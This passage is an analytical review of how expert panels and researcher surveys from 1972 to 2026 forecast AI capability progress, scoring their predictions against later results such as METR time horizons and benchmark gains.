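Later panels addressed a different worry, that AI might progress too fast. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, set up a panel on AI's long-term future and asked it to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes, up to and beyond human-level ability. Unlike Lighthill, the members were insiders. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 of them, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. Mitchell later co-chaired the National Academies' study of AI and work.

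*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel's interim report, gave no timing for anything, and nothing in it can be scored. It recorded overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, so the panel called the event improbable before agreeing on what it was. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and whether this is the start of an intelligence explosion depends on that missing definition.

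The panel described progress as graceful and, by researchers' own account, somewhat disappointing in pace. About five years later Selman reported in *Intelligence Explosion* that many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work, and that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. Results on a standard test of labelling photographs support him. The best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%. The panel's members had been close to the field but did not predict this, or at least did not write it down. The panel also warned that malicious software might one day learn about its victims and act on what it learned. This warning gets no score as a forecast because it was stated only as a possibility, but it was a better guide to the next 15 years than the panel's reassurance.

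Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, appoints a panel every five years to review progress and look ahead. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was the first report. Five of its 17 authors had sat on the AAAI panel, so the two reports are not independent. It covered eight areas of life through 2030, including transport, health care and education. 2030 has not arrived, and much of the report concerns adoption.

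The panel wrote in its summary, in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Events could prove the second half wrong but never right, and "on the horizon" could mean five years or fifty. The panel also thought it unlikely that anyone would develop machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own in the near future. That was right if the near future ended in 2021. It is harder to judge for 2026, because companies sell AI agents that pursue a user's goal for hours, and the panel's wording leaves unclear whether a goal supplied by someone else would count.

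The same report described AI systems as specialised tools, each of which took years of research to build. That was a fair description in 2016, but within about seven years a single language model could translate, write programs and answer examination questions. Anyone who had treated the description as a lasting property of AI made much the same mistake as ALPAC's readers.

In 2017, JASON, an independent group of mostly academic scientists that advises the US government on defence, wrote a report on AI for the Department of Defense. It described artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full range of human mental abilities, as a small area of research that was more famous than its results justified, and gave little weight to warnings that AI threatened human existence. JASON was right about where results were coming from at the time. Artificial general intelligence has since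 become the declared aim of several of the largest AI companies, but JASON's judgement had no deadline, so it gets no score.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had a working group on machine learning led by the statistician Peter Donnelly. The group looked five to ten years ahead and concentrated on uses, data, skills and public confidence. Most of this concerned the technology's impact, and the group made few predictions about what machine learning would be able to do by a given date.

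### A forecast that runs to 2036

The one US government report in this group did make a definite forecast. According to its covering letter of October 2016, it is "very unlikely" that machines will show broad intelligence equal to or above that of humans in the next 20 years. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which is a senior body only in a loose sense, because it is made up of officials who coordinate federal science policy. The council's subcommittee on AI, led by Ed Felten of the White House science office and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, held public workshops and drew on 161 written submissions.

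Those words imply about 12.5%, and that reading is safer than usual because the intelligence office that publishes the scale had a seat on the subcommittee. The main text of the report is more confident. In it, the council agrees with what it calls the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI will not arrive "for at least decades". Taken literally, that is close to 1% by 2036. If general AI does arrive by then, the penalty is 0.77 for the letter and 0.98 for the main text. If it doesn't, both penalties are almost zero. A scorer should use the letter, because it gives a date and a likelihood term, but should note that the main text supports a more confident forecast.

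The report also cites evidence that weakens its own forecast. In one survey, half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with 12.5% by 2036. A footnote mentions a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, in which forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. The council still advised that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, partly because it thought the same near-term measures made sense either way.

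The subcommittee's list of milestones is more useful than the forecast. The subcommittee asked researchers what would show that general AI might be approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer. The first was a single method that could do the work of several. The second was transfer learning. For example, a system trained to translate English into Spanish could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. The third was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as capably as a person.

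Large language models had met the first two milestones by about 2023, 13 years before the end of the forecast period, but nobody has built the robot. By then, a forecaster who took the list seriously would have raised their estimate well above 12.5%. The council had recommended that its subcommittee track such milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials.

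## What senior panels have said about AI since 2021

In September 2021, Stanford's AI100 study published its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. By then, the first two of the 2016 subcommittee's milestones for general AI were starting to look achievable. The 17 panel members were well placed to notice. They wrote in the preface that they had created AI algorithms or studied their effects for a living for many years, and that they offered an "insider's" perspective.

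### A promising tool and a missing ingredient

In *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the chapter most relevant to capability, the AI100 panel picked out two ideas. One was the transformer, a neural network that handles long sequences by giving more weight to the most relevant parts. The other was self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting the missing pieces of its training data. The panel called the combination "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems" because it worked on text, images and protein structures and needed little or no retraining for a new task. Developers have since used this combination to build nearly all the leading language models.

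But the panel gave similar space to several other lines of research, including meta-learning, which tries to improve the learning process itself, continual learning, in which a system learns new tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and work that rewarded game-playing programs for curiosity. The panel didn't rank these, so an official with a research budget could not have told from the chapter which to fund.

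The chapter also doesn't estimate how much better transformers would get if developers made them bigger. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power, but none of the chapter's 15 footnotes cites that paper. AI100's job was to assess the prospects for more general AI, so the omission is a gap in its coverage. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, recently gave a talk on why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), an event notice from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

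The panel was more definite about what AI lacked. It called common sense "an important missing ingredient", by which it meant a large store of unconscious knowledge about the world, an understanding of causes, and the ability to see analogies. It wrote that AI systems were "very far from human abilities in all these areas", and that "perhaps" they would never acquire common sense or general intelligence unless developers linked them more closely to the physical world.

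Neither remark can be scored as a forecast, because "very far" described 2021 and "perhaps" gives no probability. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the best models matched or beat people on doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and reasoning that combines text and images. A reader who took "very far" to mean decades would have been surprised. The remark about the physical world has held up better, since robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks such as folding clothes.

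### Statements about what AI cannot yet do

The National Academies' 2024 study of AI and work forecast that rapid technical progress was "likely to continue in the near term", according to *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024). On the US intelligence scale, "likely" has a midpoint of 67.5%. Progress did continue, so the forecast's Brier penalty is 0.11, or between 0.04 and 0.20 at the ends of the scale's range for "likely". The "trend continues" baseline, stated with certainty, scores zero. The committee got the direction right but was more cautious than it needed to be, a small fault in a body writing two years after ChatGPT.

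The committee also thought that errors, false statements and biased behaviour would probably persist "to some degree". They have persisted, but this forecast was almost impossible to get wrong, because one false answer from one system would satisfy it.

Its list of what could speed up or slow down progress gave officials little to plan with, because the committee did not say which factors it expected to prevail. More computing power, better algorithms, more investment and the volume of online data could speed progress up. The need to fix the systems' faults, public mistrust, privacy concerns and the shrinking role of universities could slow it down. The committee advised the government to track AI's progress and use in close to real time, much as the 2016 subcommittee had advised officials to watch for milestones. That is sensible advice from people who doubt their own foresight, but officials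 still had to get their forecasts elsewhere.

*How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) also lists a 2025 consensus report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. In March 2025, the report's committee reached a testable conclusion that AI tools could design fairly simple biological structures, such as individual molecules, but could not design a new self-replicating virus, partly because researchers lacked suitable training data.

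Six months later, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some differed enough from any known relative that they might count as new species.

Whether this overturned the committee's conclusion depends on what "new" means. The researchers guided the models with a well-studied natural virus, one of the smallest known, and the models had not been trained on viruses that infect people. Designing a virus from nothing, or one that infects humans, is a much harder problem, and the committee was describing the tools of early 2025. But a biosecurity official who took the conclusion as a lasting limit on AI would have had to qualify it about half a year later.

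The committee seems to have understood the risk. It recommended an "if-then" approach, in which agencies decide in advance what they will do if a particular capability or dataset appears. An official who followed that advice would have been at little disadvantage when the virus paper came out, because the paper would have triggered a response the agency had already planned.

The Academies were bolder in the June 2026 announcement of the cybersecurity consultation, which Kearney links to. They forecast that AI will raise cybersecurity risks in the near term, and added that with investment and coordination it can strengthen security in the long run. They didn't hedge the forecast about risk, but it came late. Two months earlier, Lynch had reported that AI agents solved 93% of the problems on a cybersecurity test, up from 15% in 2024.

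### What 76% of respondents doubted

In March 2025 the AAAI, whose 2009 panel had declined to give any dates, published the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel also surveyed the research community and received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence, 76% of respondents said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

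This figure doesn't show that experts think AI progress will stall, although people have quoted it as evidence that they do. One researcher might answer "very unlikely" because they think that language models are near their limit and that nothing better is in sight. Another might give the same answer because they think that companies will invent better training methods and reach general intelligence by 2028, so scaling alone won't be how it happens. These views have very different implications for a government, and the survey doesn't show how many respondents held each one.

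The question also lacks a deadline and a test for general intelligence, and "current approaches" is ambiguous. When the survey went out, companies were already training models to reason step by step, which a respondent could have counted as a current approach or as a departure from one. So the 76% can't be marked right or wrong, but anyone who took it as a forecast of slow progress was wrong. In the same month METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system completes at a stated success rate (50% in METR's main figures). The best model's time horizon was about an hour, and by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours.

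### Reports with updates built in

After an international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries and several international bodies nominate its advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

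The January 2025 report recorded that some experts expected AI capabilities to advance slowly, others rapidly, and others extremely rapidly, even over the coming months. No outcome could have contradicted that range of views. Reporting the disagreement was honest and better than presenting a false consensus, but the report did not indicate how many experts held each view or which of them had been right before.

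They were more specific about computing power. If recent trends continued, they wrote, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times as much computing power as the largest models of 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, one of those 2023 models, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the forecast implies about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that his company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>, less than a twentieth of the forecast amount. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast was about the largest model from any company and was conditional on the trend. But the computing power used in training was the wrong quantity for predicting what models could do.

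The most useful passage in the 2025 report may be a note that Bengio added at the front, because readers could learn from it when the evidence stopped, what had changed since, and in which direction to adjust. The contributors had stopped writing in early December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released test results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio described these results in the note and admitted that he was among the many experts who had until recently thought one of them out of reach.

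In October 2025 the same group began publishing shorter "key updates", because the field was changing too fast for an annual report. It attributed that year's gains mainly to new ways of training models to reason and to using more computing power when running them, rather than to larger models. The second full report, in February 2026, again left several outcomes open: progress to 2030 could slow, continue at the same rate, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate its own development. If the trend in software held, though, systems would be able to do tasks lasting several days by 2030.

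METR's figure of 27 hours is more than three working days, so by one measure that forecast came true about four years early. But that figure is for a 50% success rate. At 80% the length would be shorter, so a scorer would have to choose the rate before declaring the forecast met.

The closest any of these bodies has come to a numerical forecast is the UN panel's doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a March 2025 METR paper by Kwa, West and colleagues, reports doubling times that match both ends of that range, about seven months over six years and about four months in the most recent stretch.

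That makes it possible to test the range against a starting point of one hour in March 2025:

| Doubling time | Time horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run trend) | about 7 hours |
| 4 months (recent trend) | 32 hours |
| METR's result, November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The forecast based on the recent trend was very accurate, but the one based on the long-run trend was off by a factor of almost four. The doubling time between the two measured values is about 4.2 months, just inside the UN panel's range. METR's estimate of the current doubling time, 3.6 months, is just below that range. The comparison is rough because METR switched to new and harder tasks for its latest tests, but it suggests that the UN panel's range was sound and that officials should have planned around its faster end.

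A doubling time of seven months multiplies task length by 3.3 in a year, four months by 8, and 3.6 months by 10. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will feed into a UN meeting in May 2027. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, task length would reach between 49 and 76 hours by then at the panel's range of doubling times, and about 86 hours at METR's rate.

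News coverage can also change a forecast. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) turned task length into "task complexity", but copying 10,000 entries from one form to another takes a person a long time without being complex. Reuters also reported that the panel expected AI agents to spread in the near term, and thought that shortages of energy and high-quality data might hold growth back. The panel did not estimate when those shortages would take effect or how much they would slow growth. The measured growth rate should carry more weight until someone shows that shortages are slowing it.

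### Scaling runs short while progress speeds up

AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026. Its 12-member panel included Toby Walsh, who also helped write the 2021 report. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and computing power, drove the main advances of the past five years but is now meeting limits on both. The panel saw the frontier moving towards reasoning and towards more computing power when systems are in use.

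Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives two reasons: developers are running short of fresh, good-quality training data, and the computing power needed for the largest models has become too expensive. The panel expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

Ten days later METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models were also improving on work that is hard to score. Anyone who had taken the claim that scaling was "running out of road" to mean that AI was slowing down would have been wrong.

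The panel itself had not drawn that conclusion, and its claim about scaling can be true even so. Roughly speaking, the strength of a model depends on the computing power $C$ that developers put into training it, multiplied by the efficiency $A$ of the algorithms that use it:

$$E = C \times A$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power used for training grows fourfold in one year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective training then grows 12 times. The next year chips are expensive and computing power only doubles, but researchers find better methods and efficiency grows eightfold, so effective training grows 16 times. A panel that announced in between that computing power was running into limits would have been right, but anyone who inferred slower progress from that would have been wrong. Letting models reason longer when they are used adds a further gain that training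 computing power doesn't include.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude, Anthropic's model, have typically been too high. This supports what the AI100 panel expected of the next phase, but it is hard to reconcile with the panel's account of the past, in which scaling drove the main advances. Both may be right about different years, if scaling dominated early in the period and algorithms later. Or they may classify the same advances differently, since training a model to reason takes both a new method and a lot of computing power.

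Kaplan's evidence calls for caution because he speaks for one company and has an interest in the operation count, since California's law on frontier AI uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its threshold. The count for a final training run also leaves out the experiments that led up to it, which can be expensive. Outsiders can't easily check his claims. Lynch reports that the average score on an index of how much AI companies disclose fell from 58 to 40 points in a year, and that the most capable models often came with the least information. An academic panel therefore has to rely on estimates of training that are too high if Kaplan is right.

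The best argument for taking the panel's warning seriously also comes from Kaplan. He called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, a real shortage would slow the experiments that produce better algorithms, and $A$ would falter some time after $C$. The panel could then have spotted a slowdown early. The slowdown would show up as METR's doubling time getting longer during 2027 or 2028, but in November 2026 it was getting shorter.

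The panel's first and last conclusions suggest opposite things about the pace of AI progress. It ended by saying that progress since 2021 had been unprecedented, that few people had predicted where AI would be, and that the next five years would be just as surprising if the pace continued. That isn't a forecast either, because the panel did not say whether it expected the pace to continue.

### Counting instead of predicting

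The AI Index is an annual collection of statistics that grew out of AI100 and is not intended as a forecast. Stanford HAI published the ninth edition in April 2026, seven months before the AI100 report. It shows that agents' scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3% in a year, as Lynch reports. Their failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 3.5. On the cybersecurity test, the failure rate fell by a factor of 12 in about two years.

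An official who wanted to know in mid-2026 whether AI was slowing down would have learned more from those two numbers than from a paragraph on the limits of scaling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also covered the limits, with a highlight headed "Will Models Run Out of Data?" in its chapter on research and development, but readers could see that question alongside the results.

One weakness of Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* as a guide to the future is that percentages stop at 100. A system that solves 93% of a test cannot show another sixfold gain on it, however fast it is improving, so a reader might mistake the flattening curve for a slowdown. Time horizons have no such ceiling, although METR now has trouble finding tasks long enough to measure them. The *AI Index report* warned in its introduction that many measurements were becoming harder to rely on.

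The Index also describes AI's weaknesses better than the panels do, because it gives figures. In Stanford HAI's chapter on technical performance, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, models scored between 60% and 90%. These figures will date quickly, but readers can replace them with newer ones, which they can't do with a phrase like "very far from human abilities".

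### Forecasts, descriptions and expiry dates

| Report | What it offers on capability | Result by early December 2026 | Provision for going out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2021 | Description; one "perhaps" | Cannot be scored | New panel every five years |
| National Academies, work, 2024 | Forecast: rapid progress "likely" to continue | Happened | Advice to track progress in near real time |
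| National Academies, life sciences, 2025 | Description of a present limit | AI-written bacterial viruses within six months | "If-then" triggers |
| AAAI, 2025 | Undated opinion on one method | Open | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Range of opinions; conditional trends | Software trend ran well ahead; computing forecast open | Evidence cut-off date, chair's note, key updates |
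| UN panel, 2026 | Measured rate: doubling in 4 to 7 months | About 3.6 months | Yearly reports and thematic briefs |
| AI100, 2026 | Description of limits on one method; conditional remark on pace | Open | "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" |
| AI Index, 2026 | Measurements | Not a forecast | New edition each year |

Only the National Academies' work committee made a plain forecast about capability, and it was a safe one. The most informative numbers, in the UN report and the second safety report, were trends that other people had measured. The panels' contribution was to choose and publish them, which is useful because a minister is more likely to read a UN report than one from METR.

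When these bodies erred, they mostly underestimated the pace of progress, but the record is too limited to say by how much. The software trend, the o3 results and the bacterial viruses all came sooner than the panels' statements suggested. The 2025 safety report's computing forecast, however, may prove too high. None of the panels announced a capability that then failed to appear, but a panel that avoids predicting breakthroughs is unlikely to make that mistake.

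The AI100 panel's warning about its own report is the frankest line in any of these documents, as Constantin noticed, but it is hard to use. It applies as much to the conclusions about photographs and military AI as to the one about scaling, and it doesn't indicate whether later evidence will probably show more progress or less. In January 2025, Bengio specified both the affected conclusions and the direction of change in a note about as long as a preface. A panel that cannot revise its report could at least print the date it stopped gathering evidence and name the three or four findings most likely to change.

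## What surveys show when researchers are sorted by seniority

A survey makes each researcher forecast a date, which a committee can avoid doing. If the surveyors also know respondents' citation counts or years in the field, they can compare senior researchers' forecasts with everyone else's. Few surveys of AI researchers have done this, and their senior groups were small. In those surveys, senior researchers gave much the same dates as other published researchers, and later dates than enthusiasts for general AI.

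### Polls from 1972 and 2006

While Lighthill was writing his report, Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher who later debated him on BBC television, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his figures: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. The paper labels these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they may be head counts. Either way, about 29% of those who answered named 20 years or less, and 40% named more than 50.

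The first of these groups was wrong by 1992. The most popular answer, more than 50 years, was the best one. The field had a reputation for wild optimism, which some of its leaders had earned, but about 70% of Michie's respondents named 50 years or more. On this question they were about as cautious as Lighthill, the hydrodynamicist criticising the field, who thought nobody would build such systems in the 20th century.

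Michie did not sort his respondents by seniority. A 2006 conference at Dartmouth College came a little closer. It marked 50 years since the workshop that founded the field, and the voters included all the living participants from 1956, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. Asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds of a machine doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. Seniority may explain some of that difference, but people who attend a conference on general AI already think it is worth working on, which may also affect their forecasts.

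### The hundred most-cited authors

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most-cited authors as a separate group. They wrote to the top 100 names in Microsoft's index of academic papers, after replacing those who had died. They also wrote to members of the Greek AI association, who are ordinary published researchers, and to people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general AI. They asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

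| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 10% | for 50% | for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| General AI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most-cited authors were no more cautious than the Greek researchers, the best available stand-in for ordinary colleagues. The most-cited authors' median forecast was ten years later than the overall median of 2040, but people from conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the replies and pulled that median earlier.

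The comparison is rough because there were only 29 replies and the answers varied widely. When the answers are sorted, the margin of error on the median runs from about the 10th to the 20th.

The groups differed more about what would happen after HLMI. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of it, the Greek researchers gave 55%, and participants at the general AI conferences gave 90%. Their average estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe were 8%, 6% and 24%, respectively. Technical researchers therefore gave similar answers whether or not they were famous, while the general AI enthusiasts gave much higher probabilities.

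### The AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought surveys like this one had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he polled Fellows of the AAAI, who are chosen for sustained contributions to the field and are the nearest thing AI has to an academy of its own. He asked 193 Fellows when they expected "superintelligence", which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

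Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. In a reply in the same magazine, political scientist Allan Dafoe and computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that Bostrom's case for preparing early did not depend on superintelligence being close, so a poll about timing could not refute it.

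Another weakness in Etzioni's reading is that "more than 25 years" covers any date from 2042 on. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors expected HLMI around 2050 and gave superintelligence even odds within 30 years after that, which points to about 2080. They would have chosen the same answer as most of the Fellows. The senior researchers in both polls had said nearly the same thing, although people quoted the polls against each other.

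One of the Fellows' answers can now be checked. None of them expected superintelligence by September 2026, and no system met Bostrom's definition by then. Assuming no change would have produced the same correct forecast.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and released the last in 2026. The questions have stayed almost the same, and the later rounds include one on unsolved mathematics problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method.

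The 2023 survey's organizers collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues, about 21,800 people, and found 18,459 working email addresses. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely than others to reply. Each respondent received $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

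Half the respondents saw "fixed-probability" questions, which ask in how many years a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half saw "fixed-year" questions, which ask for the probability that it will be feasible within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three points, and the surveyors fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through them, using a standard two-parameter shape called a gamma distribution. $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to the milestone by year $t$. They then average the curves:

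$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The published date is the year in which the average curve $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. News reports often mistakenly call it the median expert's date.

The choice between the median and the mean matters when a minority holds extreme views. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that machines would be able to do every job within 50 years, the median answer was 10% but the mean was 25%, because some people gave very high numbers. The curves fitted to each person's answers can also distort them, since a two-parameter curve can't pass exactly through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. Replacing the curves barely changes the overall result, though, while using the median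 instead of the mean changes it a lot. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | All jobs automatable, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. Its definition requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the dates in the two surveys are not directly comparable.

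The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six venues and the 2022 survey only two, but respondents from the original two venues gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump. The researchers sensibly changed their minds after seeing the new systems, but anyone who relied on the 2022 date got no warning of the change.

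### Why the wording moves the date by 69 years

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labour" by 2116. Full automation means that, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should still have given similar dates.

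Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, offer several explanations and don't know which is right. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who saw the jobs question had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case just beforehand may have led them to give a later final date. "Tasks" may also bring to mind work at a computer, and "occupations" work with the hands. Some people may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when automation would be feasible.

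The disruption clause is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap by itself, because respondents would have to think a collapse of science very probable. The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. The surveyors could test it by asking some respondents to name the last occupation to be automated before they answer the HLMI question.

Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. People who named the year for an even chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, in 2040. The curve for people who gave probabilities for set years reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. Adamczewski found the same pattern in forecasts about shop assistants. The median probability given for 2043 was 50%, but 85% of the people who named a year for even odds chose 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

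Adamczewski found that the HLMI date gets far more coverage than the jobs date, so an official who hears "2047" has usually heard the answer to only one of the questions. Adamczewski's combined estimate gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is too wide to plan a budget around, but it reflects the respondents' answers more accurately than 2047 alone.

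In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, calls the experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable. Grace notes that the experts disagree so widely that most of them must be very wrong, although the group's average could still be good.

### Seniority in the 2023 survey

Senior researchers were less likely to take part. The surveyors looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not, and found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. People working in industry were also under-represented, so the survey probably missed some frontier practitioners.

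The missing senior authors can't have shifted the result much. If, to use invented numbers, they were 20% of those invited and therefore about 14% of those who replied, and they expected HLMI ten years later than the rest, weighting them at 20% would move the average by less than a year. Selection for optimism is harder to rule out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and weighting by citations would not correct that.

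The best-known evidence on seniority is a table in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It gives the share of each group who put at least a 5% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) leading to "extremely bad" results, such as human extinction.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
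| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years | 48.0% |

This table covers risk and contains no dates. It can't show whether senior people are better or worse forecasters, because nobody knows the right answer. It is also thin evidence on risk, since it omits the size of each group and each group with a higher threshold is a subset of the one above it. Concern varies little with citation count. People who have worked in a field for a long time are somewhat less concerned, but the ten-point gap between them and all respondents may be partly noise.

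Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared HLMI dates across quarters of respondents, grouped by citations and, separately, by years in their field. Neither had a significant effect, whereas people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But each quarter by citations had only 53 to 63 people, compared with 624 in the Asian group. Answers also varied widely. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% put it between seven and 50 years away. With groups that small, a five-year difference between the most and least cited could easily have gone undetected.

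The top quarter of conference authors is also not the same as an academy. Half of all respondents had worked in their area for five years or less. Some very eminent people did reply, including Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman and Peter Stone, who agreed to be named and have all led senior panels. Their answers are anonymous, so nobody can compare them with what their committees published.

### Milestones that have come due

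HLMI is too far off to show whose forecasts were right, but the surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), which reported the 2016 survey, gave a 50% chance that by 2026 AI could write a high-school essay that would earn a good grade. Chatbots could do it by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast. The paper gave the same odds for AI translating as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, which was about right. It also gave those odds for robots folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, which was too optimistic, since robots were still failing at most household tasks in 2026.

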